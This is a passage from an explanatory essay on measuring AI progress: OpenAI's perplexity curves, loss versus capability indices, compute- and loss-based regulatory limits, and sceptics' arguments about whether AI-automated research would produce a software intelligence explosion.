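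In this account, OpenAI had a small hardware overhang of its own. Both the hardware-limited and insight-limited views would be partly right, since ideas determined when the jump came and chips helped determine its size. The fast trend should end once the company has used up the backlog.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports part of this account. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began improving again with GPT-5.3. He still thinks the data suggest that AI progress is accelerating and will probably continue to. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the perplexity curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4 and admits that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that measurement explains the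 fall in perplexity, and the token change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it would not by itself change the curve's slope in 2026.

gw's explanation fits the public facts well and needs no feedback loop, so it is a better starting point than a software explosion. It would lose much of its appeal if loss kept falling this fast for another year or two without an unusual increase in training computation.

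### Loss, ability and what they leave out

Loss also captures only some of the ways developers improve AI. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The best models' scores on that index have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 22-point gap equals more than a year and a half of progress that the loss curve does not show.

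The index shows no break in 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers offered the hypothesis on 5 December that the difference arises because models vary in how much they benefit from producing more tokens. A simpler possibility is that models do not improve steadily on other tasks as they get better at predicting OpenAI's code. Either way, a sevenfold change in the slope of one curve does not mean that the speed of AI progress changed sevenfold.

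These measurements now matter in practice because regulators and companies want something to limit. Forethought warned in 2025 that rules based on computing use would quickly become outdated if software drove progress. Pachocki proposes limits based partly on loss, which account for better methods as well as more chips. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica summarises Anthropic's concerns as being that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. The question of substitution therefore arises here too, because limiting one input works poorly if developers can easily replace it with another.

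### What the sceptics say now

Hanson argued against a runaway in 2016 on the grounds that adding researchers brings weak returns and that advances in one field have to wait for advances in others. The square-root rule makes an r above 1 harder to reach but, as the formula shows, still possible. Newer sceptics put more weight on limited computing power, or on how far AI still is from doing research by itself. Davidson and Houlden expect that a software explosion could last for at least several orders of magnitude of progress in algorithms, but they report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt it could last for more than one. One order of magnitude is about three doublings, which is too little to make chip supply irrelevant.

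Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the premise that full automation is close. He compares the length of task that forecasters expect AI to complete with what OpenAI and Google report from their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, he finds that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times Google's. He reconstructs the best performance on 1 September as 26.7 hours, while the companies' central figures imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. He also finds that the gap is growing.

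His critics reply that some of the internal tasks may be impossible, which would lower any success rate, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Even so, his evidence is a good reason not to assume that an AI that succeeds at neat, checkable tasks is ready to run a research programme. The evidence mostly concerns when AI might automate research, not what r would be afterwards. If automation took a long time to arrive, chip makers would have time to build more computers for automated researchers to use.

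In the spring of 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. He suggested watching the price of computing, which should rise if algorithms improve much faster than the supply of chips grows. Better algorithms make each chip more valuable, so a software explosion would not necessarily make hardware cheap or unimportant to its owners. H100 rents rose that spring, which was consistent with this, although a shortage of chips for ordinary customers would also have raised them.

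Davidson says the question "still could go either way". Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating after AI automates its own research, he expects it to become two to three times as fast. With computing capacity also growing 3.3-fold a year, takeoff would be quick by ordinary standards, but more chips would still speed it up.
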